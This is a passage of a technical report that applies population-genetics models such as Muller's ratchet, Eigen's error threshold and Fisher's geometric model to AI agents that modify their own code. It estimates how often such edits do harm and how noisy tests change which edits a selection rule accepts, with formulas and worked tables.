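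These figures count individuals after mutation and before selection. Baake and Gabriel prefer to count after selection, which replaces *U*/*s* with *U*(1 − *s*)/*s* and, for *s* = 0.2, gives 135 individuals instead of 82.

When *n₀* is greater than 1, clicks are rare, and their probability falls exponentially as *N* grows, according to *Diffusion approximations in population genetics and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2021). Rearranging *n₀* > 1 gives a rough threshold for any population. Harmful mutations will accumulate quickly if each reduces fitness by less than *U*/ln *N*. For twenty versions, that threshold is 17% if *U* = 0.5 and about 3% if *U* = 0.1.

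The speed of Muller's ratchet depends on more than the size of the best class. *Loss of least-loaded class in asexual populations due to drift and epistasis* (2008) finds that it also depends on *s*, contrary to earlier work. *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2012) gives a rate that falls exponentially with *n₀* × *s*, multiplied by a factor that depends on *U*/*s*, and simulations with *U*/*s* from 1 to 30 confirm it. If two populations each have 82 mutation-free individuals, but *s* is 0.2 in one and 0.02 in the other, *n₀* × *s* is about 16 in the first and 1.6 in the second. When selection is weak, the best class recovers slowly after losing members by chance, so further losses can eliminate it.

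Nobody has found a simple exact formula for the ratchet's rate. *How often does the ratchet click?* (2007) calls it elusive despite the apparent simplicity of Haigh's model. A natural shortcut is to calculate the chance that the whole best class vanishes in a single generation, but *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet* points out that the class may first shrink to an unusually low number and disappear later.

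Extremely mild mutations accumulate fastest but do little damage. A lineage gains at most about *U* harmful mutations per generation on average, so it loses at most about *U* × *s* of its fitness each generation. With *U* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.001, it would lose no more than about 5% over a hundred generations. The dangerous mutations are mild enough that selection doesn't remove them, but harmful enough to matter once they add up.

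Recombination can slow or stop the ratchet by rebuilding a mutation-free individual from two damaged parents, much as developers might merge the sound routines of two agents. The ratchet also slows if each additional mutation does more harm than the one before, because selection then acts more strongly on the damaged population. Even a very small increase in harm from one mutation to the next is enough to halt the ratchet, according to the 2008 paper. Helpful mutations can also cancel or reverse the losses.

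### The error threshold

The result *W* = exp(−*U*) can't hold if even the worst mutants have a fitness above exp(−*U*), because a population's mean fitness can't be lower than that of its least fit member. Mutation and selection then can't balance, and the best type disappears even from an infinite population. The chemist Manfred Eigen found this limit in 1971 while modelling molecules that copied themselves before life began.

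In Eigen's model, each individual is a sequence of *L* symbols, and each symbol has a chance *u* of changing during copying. One sequence, the *master sequence*, has fitness *σ*, and every other sequence has fitness 1. Biologists call a map from sequences to fitness a *fitness landscape*, and this one is flat except for a single sharp peak at the master sequence.

A copy of the master sequence is perfect with probability *Q* = (1 − *u*)ᴸ. Let *x* be the master sequence's share of the population. The mean fitness is *σx* + 1 − *x*. If mutants never turn back into the master sequence,

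*x*(new) = *σQx* / (*σx* + 1 − *x*).

Setting *x*(new) equal to *x* gives a stable share of

*x* = (*σQ* − 1) / (*σ* − 1),

which is positive only if *σQ* > 1. The best type must produce more than one perfect copy of itself for every copy that an ordinary sequence produces. Since (1 − *u*)ᴸ is close to exp(−*uL*) when *u* is small, the condition becomes

*L* < ln *σ* / *u*.

For *σ* = 2 and *u* = 0.001, the limit is 693 symbols. The master sequence makes up 81% of the population at a length of 100, 21% at 500, 10% at 600 and 0.3% at 690, and it is gone at 700. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the advantage *σ*, so raising *σ* to 10 increases it to just 2,303 symbols. Cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the limit by ten.

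Some evidence for such a limit comes from viruses that store their genes in RNA. Baake and Gabriel report that these viruses don't survive when chemicals raise their mutation rate beyond two or three times its natural level, presumably because they have crossed this limit. Baake and Gabriel add that these measurements are crude and reveal little about the transition itself.

### Finite populations and rival definitions

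In a finite population without back mutation, chance will eventually remove the master sequence at any error rate above zero. But the expected time until this loss grows by several orders of magnitude as the error rate falls below the threshold, so the formula for infinite populations still gives the error rate below which the master sequence lasts a long time.

Small populations cross the threshold at lower error rates, but researchers disagree about how much lower. Martin Nowak and Peter Schuster made the classic estimate in 1989:

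*u** ≈ ln *σ* / *L* − 2√(*σ* − 1) / (*L*√*N*).

Berger (2019), in *Expansion of an error threshold for a finite population*, derived a larger correction for sequences with *κ* possible symbols at each position:

*u** ≈ ln *σ* / *L* − √(2(*σ* − 1) ln *κ*) / √(*LN*).

With *σ* = 2, an infinite population of binary sequences, each 10,000 symbols long, would tolerate an average of 0.693 errors per copy. For a population of one million, Nowak and Schuster's formula lowers this limit to 0.691 and Berger's lowers it to about 0.575.

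Most of the gap arises because the formulas use different criteria for the threshold. Nowak and Schuster looked for the error rate at which the population no longer has a stable state containing the master sequence. Berger looked for the rate at which the time to lose the master sequence equals the time to find it again by chance. Finding it again takes a very long time, on the order of *κᴸ*, the number of possible sequences, so a population has to keep the master sequence for about that long to pass Berger's test. If *σ* and *κ* are both 2, populations with fewer members than the sequence has symbols never pass it, and Berger concludes that they have no threshold.

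For an agent, the right standard is the expected survival time of the working version, not this comparison. Developers start with a working version and want to keep it for a few hundred rounds, and they don't expect random edits to rediscover it.

Alves and Fontanari, in *Error threshold in finite populations*, dispute the form of the correction. Their model gives a shift proportional to 1/*N* instead of 1/√*N*, and they argue that Nowak and Schuster's simulations can't distinguish the two. They also reject the common definition of the threshold as the error rate at which the master sequence vanishes, because back mutation in sequences of finite length keeps that sequence's expected share of the population above zero. They instead define the threshold as the error rate at which the population's average distance from the master sequence fluctuates most.

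*A Finite Population Model of Molecular Evolution* (Dixit, Srivastava and Vishnoi, 2012) notes that there is no consensus on how to define the error threshold, and uses the lowest error rate at which the population comes close to a uniform mixture of all sequences. This value depends on how one measures closeness, although in their model it approaches the infinite-population value as *N* grows. Baake and Gabriel would reserve the term for an abrupt change in the equilibrium of an infinite population. A developer who reads that a system is "below the error threshold" therefore needs to know which definition the author used.

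### Landscapes without a threshold

Many fitness landscapes have no error threshold. Suppose each of the *L* symbols contributes separately to fitness, so that every error multiplies fitness by 1 − *s*. Mean fitness and the share of correct symbols then decline gradually as the error rate rises. Baake and Gabriel consider this a reason not to define the threshold as the loss of the fittest sequence, because when sequences are very long, the population loses it at any error rate above zero without any abrupt change.

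A threshold tends to appear when further errors stop reducing fitness. On Eigen's flat landscape, the first error removes the whole advantage and later ones do no further harm, so heavily damaged sequences reproduce as well as slightly damaged ones. If each new error does at least as much proportional harm as the last, selection keeps removing the worst sequences and there is no threshold. Günter Wagner and Peter Krall proved a related result for infinitely long sequences. As long as *U* is below 1, the fittest type always persists if fitness falls towards zero as mutations accumulate, but not if fitness has a floor above zero.

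The repair agent could match either landscape. If broken versions score zero and have no children, the landscape has no floor. But the developers might give every version a minimum chance of having a child, perhaps to preserve variety. That minimum is a floor, so damaged versions could crowd out the best one.

### Survival of the flattest

In a population where every child mutates, a type's success depends on both its fitness and how well its children withstand mutation. Suppose one version of the repair agent has fitness 70 but breaks easily, with *U* = 0.5 harmful changes per child. Another has fitness 60 and sturdier code, with *U* = 0.2. If damaged children leave few descendants, each type grows roughly in proportion to its fitness times exp(−*U*). This gives 42 for the fragile version and 49 for the sturdy one, which takes over despite its lower fitness. If the developers make a quarter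 as many changes per round, the figures become 62 and 57, and the fragile version wins.

Biologists call this *survival of the flattest*, because a low, broad fitness peak beats a high, narrow one. Claus Wilke and colleagues used the phrase in a 2001 paper in *Nature* on digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs that compete inside a simulated computer. Harris cites later experiments with viruses that confirm the effect, and gives a formula for bell-shaped peaks. A population around a peak of height *f* grows by a factor

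*λ* = *f* × [2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*))]^(*d*/2)

per generation, where *d* is the number of directions in which mutation can move a type. The ratio *ν* is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the square of the peak's width. In two directions, with one peak twice as high as the other but only a tenth as wide, the formula gives:

| Peak | Height | Growth under strong mutation | Growth under weak mutation |
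|---|---|---|---|
| High and narrow | 2 | 0.76 (*ν* = 1) | 1.46 (*ν* = 0.1) |
| Low and broad | 1 | 0.90 (*ν* = 0.01) | 0.97 (*ν* = 0.001) |

Developers can't tell which peak a version is on by testing only its current ability. They would have to make many children from it and test those too.

Harris doesn't apply this formula to AI systems that design their successors. The formula assumes that each mutation is as likely as its reverse, whereas these systems make deliberate, mostly one-way changes. In Harris's own model, a lineage's long-run success depends on the average fitness of its descendants, so a program that scores well can still lose out if it designs poor successors.

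### Turing machines that reach the limit

In *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, Musso and Feverati (2011) tested the threshold on programs in the form of Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. Each rule in their machines had three entries: the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

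The simulation started with 300 one-state machines and ran for 50,000 generations. In each generation, new inactive states appeared at a fixed rate, and every entry in every machine changed at random with probability *p*. The machines then competed in pairs to reproduce a tape with the binary digits of π. A machine gained one point for every 1 in the right place and lost three for every 1 in a wrong place, so the highest possible score was 125. The winner of each pair made two copies of itself and the loser made none, while tied machines made one copy each.

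The threshold follows from the same reasoning as Eigen's. When the best machines are rare, they win nearly all their contests and double in number. They persist only if more than half of their copies escape harmful mutation. A mutation matters only if it hits a rule that the machine actually uses, and nearly all such mutations do harm. A machine with *n* rules in use therefore needs (1 − *p*)³ⁿ > 1/2, which gives

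*n* < −ln 2 / (3 ln(1 − *p*)).

The limit is 635 rules at *p* = 0.000364 and only 52 at *p* = 0.00444.

Across 3,740 runs with different mutation rates and growth rates, the best machines seldom exceeded their limit by much. At high mutation rates, they reached it early and stopped improving. Their scores then fluctuated around a base level because better machines kept appearing but soon died out. The highest average score, 50.6, occurred at an intermediate mutation rate, 0.000364. Lower rates produced too little variation, and higher rates limited how much working code the machines could keep.

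No machine scored above 70, although 300 rules are enough for a perfect score and some machines had more than that in use. The machines used their rules wastefully. Those that scored 47 had between 131 and 443 rules in use, and machines near the limit took a very long time to find more efficient arrangements.

Musso and Feverati's main finding is that improvement itself drives populations towards the threshold. Better machines usually had more rules in use (correlation 0.95), and each extra rule was another target for mutation. Their mathematical model predicts the same result in any system where copying is imperfect, better programs are easier to damage, and some improvement is always possible. They describe it as a toy model, with a single goal that never changes.

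For an agent, the result suggests a risk of plateau more than of collapse. The machines kept most of what they had gained but couldn't build on it. They also had no exact copies to return to, because every machine faced mutation in every generation. Musso and Feverati suggest starting with a high mutation rate and lowering it as the working code grows.

### Applying the formulas to agents

Each symbol has a rough counterpart in a self-modifying agent:

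| Symbol | In the biological models | In a self-modifying agent |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Individuals in the population | Versions that can still have children |
| *U* | New harmful mutations per child | Harmful changes per child, before testing |
| *s* | Share of fitness lost to one mutation | Share of expected children lost to one harmful change |
| *u* | Chance of an error in each symbol | No fixed counterpart |
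| *L* | Length of the sequence | Amount of code that edits could damage |
| *σ* | Advantage of the best type | Children of the best version for each child of a damaged one |

The argument for a length limit is weak here because *u* has no counterpart. Storage errors occur at a fixed rate per bit, but error-correcting codes make them negligible. The repair agent, however, may make one edit per round whether its code has 1,000 lines or 100,000. Baake and Gabriel note that the inverse relation between length and error rate arises when the number of mutations grows with length but the advantage of the best type doesn't. If the number of edits stays fixed, longer code doesn't necessarily cause more harm.

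Part of Eigen's condition still applies without *L*. Let *h* be the probability that an edit harms a child. If every version is replaced each round and damaged versions stay damaged, the best version persists only if *σ*(1 − *h*) > 1. The limit on *h* is one half when *σ* = 2 and one sixth when *σ* = 1.2. Larger programs may still be easier to break, since an edit to one routine can upset others that depend on it. Developers can check this by measuring *h* as the code grows. If *h* rises, the agent could stall as the Turing machines did.

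Agents' edits are larger than mutations and seldom independent. Exp(−*U*), where *U* is the average number of harmful mutations per child, is the chance that a child escapes harm when many small mutations occur independently. If an agent makes one edit per round and 60% of edits do harm, 40% of its children escape harm, whereas exp(−0.6) would give 55%. The load formula should therefore use the measured share of undamaged children instead of exp(−*U*).

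A more basic difference is that an agent chooses its edits, so the helpful ones may outweigh the harmful ones. Gerrish, Colato and Sniegowski (2012), in *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection*, give a condition for decline that covers both kinds. If *U* now counts all mutations and *δ* is their average effect on the logarithm of fitness, mean fitness falls when

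−*Uδ* > the variance of log fitness in the population.

Suppose the log fitness of an agent's versions has a standard deviation of 0.1 and therefore a variance of 0.01. Selection raises the mean log fitness each round by an amount equal to the variance. If each child receives one modification with an average effect of −0.02, the mean therefore falls by 0.01 per round. The modifications also increase the variance, so selection raises the mean by more in later rounds. The decline stops once the variance reaches 0.02, but in a small population the variance may never get that high, in which case the decline continues.

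If the average effect is positive, the left side is negative, so the condition can't hold however many modifications the agent makes. Gerrish and colleagues consider a positive average very unlikely in organisms, because there are far more ways to damage a complex organism than to improve it. Developers have to measure whether the same is true of an agent that chooses its edits.

The ability to restore old versions makes the largest difference. Muller's ratchet can't be reversed because organisms keep no exact copies of their ancestors, but an agent with an archive can return to a version from 200 rounds ago. Harris's model shows how much this matters. Without further assumptions, fitness in the model can fall to zero. Even if each program has some minimum chance of producing a child at least as fit as itself, mean fitness may still fluctuate forever. Harris adds a condition called *η-locking*,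 under which every program has at least a probability *η* of producing a locked copy that only ever makes exact copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper bound, mean fitness converges to the best value that the process can reach.

Fitness in Harris's model isn't the same as capability, so the theorem guarantees only that the process keeps what its evaluators reward. Developers can have an exact copy of the best version in the archive and still restart from a worse one that scored higher by luck.

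An agent that keeps a single version and no archive can still lose ability in much the same way as a population under the ratchet. Each time its rule accepts a harmful child, the better parent is permanently lost. Suppose the repair agent solves 60 of 100 tasks on average, parent and child take separate tests, and the child replaces its parent if it scores higher. A child that solves 57 on average will replace its parent about 31% of the time, but one that solves 40 on average will do so only about once in 600 tries. Test noise thus acts like chance in a small population, letting mild harm accumulate while selection stops nearly all severe harm.

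## Estimating what share of modifications do harm

Whether selection can keep up with harmful edits depends on how often they occur and how much damage each one does. Developers have to measure both, because both vary with the agent, the part being modified and how capable the agent already is. The *distribution of effects* describes what share of modifications lower capability, leave it unchanged or raise it, and by how much.

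### Measuring the distribution

An experimenter can estimate the share of harmful edits by having one version of the repair agent make 200 children, each with one edit, and testing each child on many fresh tasks. The experimenter keeps every child, including any that crash, so that the results reflect the effect of editing alone, without an acceptance rule removing the bad ones.

A short test can badly overestimate the share of edits that do harm. Suppose 30% of edits lower capability by 3 percentage points, 60% change nothing and 10% raise it by 3 points, and long testing has shown that the parent's capability is 60%. On a test of 100 tasks, about 51% of the children will score below 60, although only 30% are worse than the parent. Most of the error comes from neutral edits, because nearly half of the unchanged children score below 60 by chance.

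A longer test doesn't solve this by itself, because an unchanged child scores below its parent about half the time no matter how many tasks it attempts. Developers also need to set a margin and count only the children that score below the parent by more than that. With 2,400 tasks per child, test noise has a standard deviation of one point, and a margin of 1.5 points gives an estimate of 32%, which is close to the true share.

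That method takes 480,000 attempted repairs. A cheaper one estimates only the mean and spread of the effects, using the fact that independent variances add:

observed variance = variance of true effects + variance of test noise.

If the 200 children take the 100-task test and their scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, when noise alone would give 4.9, the true effects have a standard deviation of about √(49 − 24) = 5 points. This takes only 20,000 attempts, but estimating the harmful share from the mean and standard deviation of the effects requires assuming a shape for their distribution.

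Developers can also let every working child replace its parent, regardless of score, and track how scores change over many rounds. An average loss of half a point is hard to see in one child but adds up to 40 points over 80 rounds. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, applied this reasoning to the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. In a run without selection on score, the agents started at 20% and never scored above 23.3% in 80 iterations. Simulations of that run suggest that the average working edit gained no more than about half a point.

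Developers who picked the parent for its high score should retest it before using any of these methods, because a lucky score would make even neutral edits look harmful.

### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a simple model that explains why harmful changes become more common as a design improves. In this model, a design is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its *n* traits, and the best design is another point at distance *d*. A random change moves the design a distance *r* in a random direction. The change helps if it brings the design closer to the best point.

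Let *θ* be the angle between the move and the straight line to the best design. By the law of cosines,

(new distance)² = *d*² + *r*² − 2*dr* cos *θ*,

so the change helps only if cos *θ* > *r*/(2*d*). For a random direction in many dimensions, cos *θ* roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*. The chance that a change helps is therefore about

1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / (2*d*)),

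where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

For *n* = 100 and *r* = 0.2, a change has a 16% chance of helping at *d* = 1 but only a 2% chance at *d* = 0.5, where more changes of that size overshoot or miss. Halving *r* to 0.1 restores the chance to 16%, because only the ratio *r*/*d* matters when *n* is fixed. Very small changes help almost half the time, but each one gains at most *r*, and a noisy test may fail to detect a gain that small.

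A random change is harmful on average at any distance *d*, because cos *θ* averages zero and the change therefore adds an average of *r*² to the squared distance. The standard deviation around that average is 2*dr*/√*n*, which shrinks as *d* shrinks, so fewer changes reduce the distance.

Nobody can determine *n* or *d* from an agent's code, so we can't use the formula to calculate the actual share of the agent's modifications that do harm. The model also assumes a single best design and leaves out neutral changes, which are common in software.

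### Random edits to working software

Programmers often describe software as brittle. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested this on 22 programs, 14 of them in real use. They copied a statement or instruction to a random place, deleted one, or swapped two, and ran the program's tests. They edited only code that the tests run, and they counted variants that compiled to identical machine code as one.

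On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed every test, and the share was at least 21.2% for every original program. The researchers call this share *mutational robustness*. The other edited programs, about 63%, failed to compile or failed at least one test.

This experiment couldn't detect improvements, because the original programs already passed all their tests. In a second experiment, the group planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that still passed the original tests. Separate tests showed that at least one variant had accidentally fixed a planted bug in eight of the programs. In total, 207 of the 55,000 variants fixed a bug, or about one in 270. Random edits to these programs would therefore be roughly 63% harmful and 37% neutral, with about one in a thousand helpful.

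The share of modifications that help depends on how much there is to fix. In one program, the number of bugs that random edits repaired rose almost in proportion to the number of bugs planted. In Fisher's model, too, random changes help more often when a design is further from the best one.

### Does passing the tests mean no harm?

In *mutation testing*, software engineers damage a program to see whether its tests detect the damage. If the damaged program passes, they take this as a sign that the tests are weak, unless the program is equivalent to the original. Schulte and colleagues object that two different programs can both be correct. For example, a sorting program may sort the right half of a list before the left half and still produce the same result.

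In a manual check of 35 passing variants of a simple sorting program, all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did extra or redundant work.

But a sorting program is unusually easy to test thoroughly. When the group replaced its tests with one that checked only that the program ran without crashing, 84.8% of the edited programs passed, compared with about 27% under the proper tests. More than half of all edits therefore broke the sorting without causing a crash.

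Tests of larger programs probably miss some harm too. Among programs from real software projects, whose tests ran only 38% of the statements on average, 43.7% of variants passed. Among programs with much more thorough tests, 29.8% passed. If the larger programs were only as robust as the thoroughly tested ones, about a third of their passing variants would contain undetected harm, though Schulte and colleagues consider the difference between the two groups small. The groups also differ in size and purpose, so the true figure could be lower.

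*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) looks for the regions of Java programs where edits are most likely to be neutral, and its definition of neutral has this limitation. A variant counts as neutral if it passes the same tests as the original and at least one test runs the edited region. For the repair agent, an edit that adds redundant work could be neutral on a test without a time limit but harmful to users who need results within one.

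### Code growth as a defence

*Genetic programming* is a branch of evolutionary computation that breeds programs by mutating and recombining them. The programs often grow longer over the generations without scoring better. One explanation is that useless code protects useful code from damage.

Suppose a program has 100 lines, all of them working, and each child receives one edit at a random line. Every edit hits working code, but if the program gains 100 lines that do nothing, only half the edits do, and with 300 such lines only a quarter do. The longer program scores no higher, but more of its children survive undamaged, so longer programs spread, which is a form of survival of the flattest.

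Idle lines protect the working lines only if the number of edits per child stays fixed. If each line has its own chance of mutating, as each table entry did in Musso and Feverati's Turing machines, the idle lines receive additional mutations and the working lines mutate as often as they would without them.

Starting from a small sorting program, Schulte and colleagues made 100 variants that passed the tests, edited those to make 100 more, and continued until every variant was 250 edits away from the original. Both the average length and the share of harmless edits rose. When they rejected any variant longer than the original, the share of harmless edits still rose slightly, so idle code explained only part of the increase. Length may also increase because far more long programs than short ones produce any given behavior.

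A falling share of harmful edits may therefore mean that a self-modifying agent has accumulated unused code, not that it has become better at editing. Developers can check by removing the unused code and measuring the share again. Unused code also increases computation, because the language model has to process a longer program each time the agent reads its own files.

### Random and directed modification

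A language model processes the program and a record of what went wrong, then writes a change intended to fix the problem. Results for random edits, such as copying a statement to a random place, may therefore be weak evidence of how often the model's changes do harm.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this objection in general terms. They are replying to Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They don't discuss loss of capability, but their point about variation applies to it. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Engineers can partly predict the effects of a change, so technology can advance in larger leaps than organisms do. Aircraft designs, for example, came partly from trial and error and partly from knowledge of aerodynamics. Boudry and Friederich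 expect self-improving AI systems to direct their own development in a similar way. Boudry's popular version of the argument, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), contrasts random variation and blind selection with directed variation and guided selection.

The objection is weaker when the system being modified is poorly understood. Boudry and Friederich note that breeders who knew nothing about the molecular basis of inheritance sometimes produced poisonous crops, and that opaque AI systems could return engineers to that kind of trial and error. A repair agent is more like the breeder when it alters its learned parameters, and more like the aircraft engineer when it edits readable code.

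Model-written edits are not random. If one random edit leaves all tests passing 37% of the time, ten independent random edits would leave them all passing about once in 22,000 tries. Yet Rong He found that 49% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's attempts to edit itself on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, produced a working agent. Producing a working agent is a lower standard than passing every test, but extensive random changes to the code would hardly ever meet it.

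Fisher's model can include direction by giving cos *θ* a positive average, *c*, instead of zero. The chance that a change helps becomes roughly

1 − Φ(√*n* [*r*/(2*d*) − *c*]).

For *n* = 100 and *r* = 0.2, this gives:

| Average direction (*c*) | Helpful at *d* = 1 | At *d* = 0.5 | At *d* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 16% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.4 | over 99% | 98% | 50% |

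Directing changes even weakly towards improvement raises their average effect and can make it positive, which it never is for random changes in this model. But the share of helpful changes still falls as the design improves, unless the changes become smaller or better aimed.

Directing the edits can also widen the spread of effects, because an editor that usually keeps a program working can make larger changes. In Rong He's analysis, a typical edit by the Darwin Gödel Machine repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. The average change among 39 working children was +1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero with so few children. The standard deviation was 7.2 points, or about 6.4 after subtracting an estimate of test noise. If the true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 6.4, about 43% of working children were worse than their parents.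 Out of 100 attempts, about 51 would then produce no working agent, 21 a worse one and 28 a better one.

### How well the edits are aimed

The Darwin Gödel Machine usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random and shows it to a model that proposes an improvement. Rong He used this random choice to test whether the chosen task influenced the edit. If it did, the child should solve that task more often than it solves the parent's other failed tasks.

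Choosing a failed task to prompt a modification did not make the child agent more likely to repair that task. Across 145 modifications, children repaired the chosen task 12 times, while 16.4 repairs would be expected if the choice made no difference. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more. However, the model that proposed the modifications was told to suggest general improvements, and the agent that carried them out never saw the failed task. An edit that helps equally with every failed task would also show no advantage on the chosen one. The models involved, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

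In a controlled experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, made well-aimed edits to its own instructions. The model answered 180 reasoning questions by following written instructions, then revised those instructions after seeing one question it had failed and the correct answer. When the original instructions were sound, the revised versions led the model to answer the question it had seen correctly 52% of the time, and other questions it had failed 27% of the time. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, and only 4 of 27 revised versions scored higher than the originals.

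When Rong He planted false rules in the instructions, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, 21 of 28 revisions scored higher than their parent, and the average gain was 5.4 points. These rules affected many questions, so a single repair could correct many answers.

### The share of model-written edits that fail

Recent measurements also come from systems that edit programs other than the agent itself. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examined the logs of AutoSOTA, in which language models try to improve published machine-learning code. The share of helpful modifications fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and the average gain from a helpful one shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%. Fisher's model predicts such a decline, although the system may also have tried its best ideas first.

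*TDAD* (2026), a paper on reducing the faults that coding agents introduce, describes a loop in which an agent edited the paper's own tool. The loop accepted 4 of 15 changes, but it measured results on only 5 to 25 tasks, so some of the acceptances and rejections may have been due to chance.

| Edits | Share that succeeded | What the rest include |
|---|---|---|
| He: revisions of sound instructions | 15% (4 of 27) | Scores no higher than the parent's |
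| He: revisions of instructions with planted errors | 75% (21 of 28) | Scores no higher than the parent's |
| Ji and Ding: iterations 1–2 | 70% | No gain, lower scores, crashes, timeouts, invalid edits |
| Ji and Ding: iteration 6 onwards | 43% | The same |
| *TDAD* | 27% (4 of 15) | Changes the loop didn't accept |

None of these failure rates measures the share of modifications that do harm, because a modification that does nothing also fails to improve the score. Such modifications can be very common. When Rong He had a model rewrite the instructions and helper code of a small tool-using agent, 186 of 357 usable rewrites reproduced the agent exactly.

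Studies also differ in which attempts they exclude from their totals. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a model that writes an invalid program gets up to five more tries, and only a valid program counts as a mutation. A better log would include the invalid attempts. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) logs 1,197 trials, with the score change of each valid trial and the type of failure of each invalid one.

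Fewer successful revisions do not necessarily mean more harmful ones. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had four rounds to revise its repairs of 55 real software faults, without changing its own code. The paper describes the loop as "wasteful rather than harmful", because the agent did less and less in later rounds instead of doing damage. The paper also reports that a simple count of improving rounds made the stronger model look worse, because the loop recorded a perfect score for every round after a task passed.

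### Errors of judgement and interactions

A directed edit still does harm if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. One of Rong He's planted rules was to write counts as words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In half of the 12 cases, the diagnosis was that the model had failed to follow the rule, although it had followed it exactly. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two made the wording of the bad rule firmer.

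Judgement may also get worse as changes accumulate. Ji and Ding gave language models pairs of proposed changes from the AutoSOTA logs and asked which would improve the program more. They showed each pair in both orders and counted only consistent answers. The models chose correctly 83% of the time when few successful changes had accumulated, but only 57% after three or more, which is little better than guessing. The models also gave consistent answers more often in the later cases. Showing them short records of similar past attempts raised their accuracy in the later cases to 84%. The later choices may have been harder, so the experiment doesn't prove that accumulated changes caused the drop.

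Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful edit, because parts of a program interact. In the experiment with sound instructions, many revisions dropped or altered a line that limited the length of answers and set their format. More than half of the newly broken answers ran out of space, used the wrong format or lacked a final answer line. When Rong He placed the format rules outside the editable text in a second study, the average loss from sound instructions fell to one point or less. The studies differed in other ways, so this may not be the only reason.

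Interactions become more costly as an agent improves, because it has more working behaviour to break. Suppose an edit repairs a share *ρ* of the tasks an agent fails and breaks a share *β* of those it solves. If the agent fails a share *f* of all tasks, its score changes by

*ρf* − *β*(1 − *f*).

The change is positive only when the failure rate *f* exceeds *β*/(*ρ* + *β*), where *ρ* is the share of failures repaired and *β* is the share of correct answers broken. Rong He's revisions of the faulty instructions repaired 25% of failures and broke 11% of correct answers, so the break-even failure rate is 31%. Edits with the same rates would raise the score of an agent that solves half its tasks by 7 points, but lower that of an agent that solves 80% by about 4.

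## Deciding on one modification with a noisy test

An agent whose edits are mostly harmful can still improve if its acceptance rule rejects enough of the harmful ones. A developer who knows the average effect of an edit, how much the effects vary and how noisy the test is can calculate the average true effect of an accepted edit. That average may be negative even though every accepted edit raised the test score.

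### The expected effect of an accepted change

Measure everything in percentage points of capability, and suppose that:

- the effects of modifications follow a bell curve with mean −*m* and standard deviation *s*, so *m* is the average harm;
- test noise adds a random error to each measured gain, and this error follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *q*;
- the rule accepts a child if its measured gain over its parent exceeds *c*, the *bar*.

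The measured gain *g* is the true effect *d* plus an independent error, so *g* follows a bell curve with mean −*m* and standard deviation *w* = √(*s*² + *q*²).

Begin with a single child. When *d* and *g* both follow bell curves in this way, the average *d* for a given *g* lies on a straight line with slope Cov(*d*, *g*)/Var(*g*). The error has nothing to do with *d*, so the covariance is *s*², and

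mean of *d* given *g* = −*m* + (*s*²/*w*²)(*g* + *m*).

Now average over the children that pass. Let *z* = (*c* + *m*)/*w*, which is how far the bar lies above the average measured gain, in standard deviations. Write *φ*(*x*) for the height of the standard bell curve at *x*. A child passes with probability 1 − Φ(*z*). The slope of *φ* at *x* is −*xφ*(*x*), so the integral of *xφ*(*x*) from *z* upwards is *φ*(*z*), and a standard normal value that exceeds *z* averages *φ*(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)). The accepted children therefore have a mean measured gain of −*m* + *wφ*(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)). Putting this into the straight line gives their mean true effect:

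−*m* + (*s*²/*w*) × *φ*(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)).

A rejected child leaves the lineage as it was, so the expected change per proposal is this figure times the probability of acceptance.

### A worked example

Suppose the repair agent solves about half its tasks, and its edits lower that success rate by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. About 16% of edits then help. If parent and child each attempt *n* separate tasks, each score has a variance of 2,500/*n*, and the difference between the scores has a variance of *q*² = 5,000/*n*.

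With 100 tasks each, *q* is 7.07, *w* is 7.35 and *z* is 0.27 for a bar of zero. The ratio *φ*(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)) is 0.98, so an accepted change has an average effect of −2 + (4/7.35) × 0.98, or about −1.5 points. The table gives other cases.

| Tasks each | Bar | Children accepted | Measured gain if accepted | True effect if accepted | Effect per proposal | Helpful edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
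| 100 | 0 | 39% | +5.2 | −1.5 | −0.58 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 25% | +1.8 | −0.3 | −0.08 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 6.7% | +3.8 | +0.6 | +0.039 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4.8% | +4.2 | +0.8 | +0.037 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.4% | +6.9 | +2.0 | +0.008 | 2% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 16% | +1.1 | +1.1 | +0.167 | 100% |

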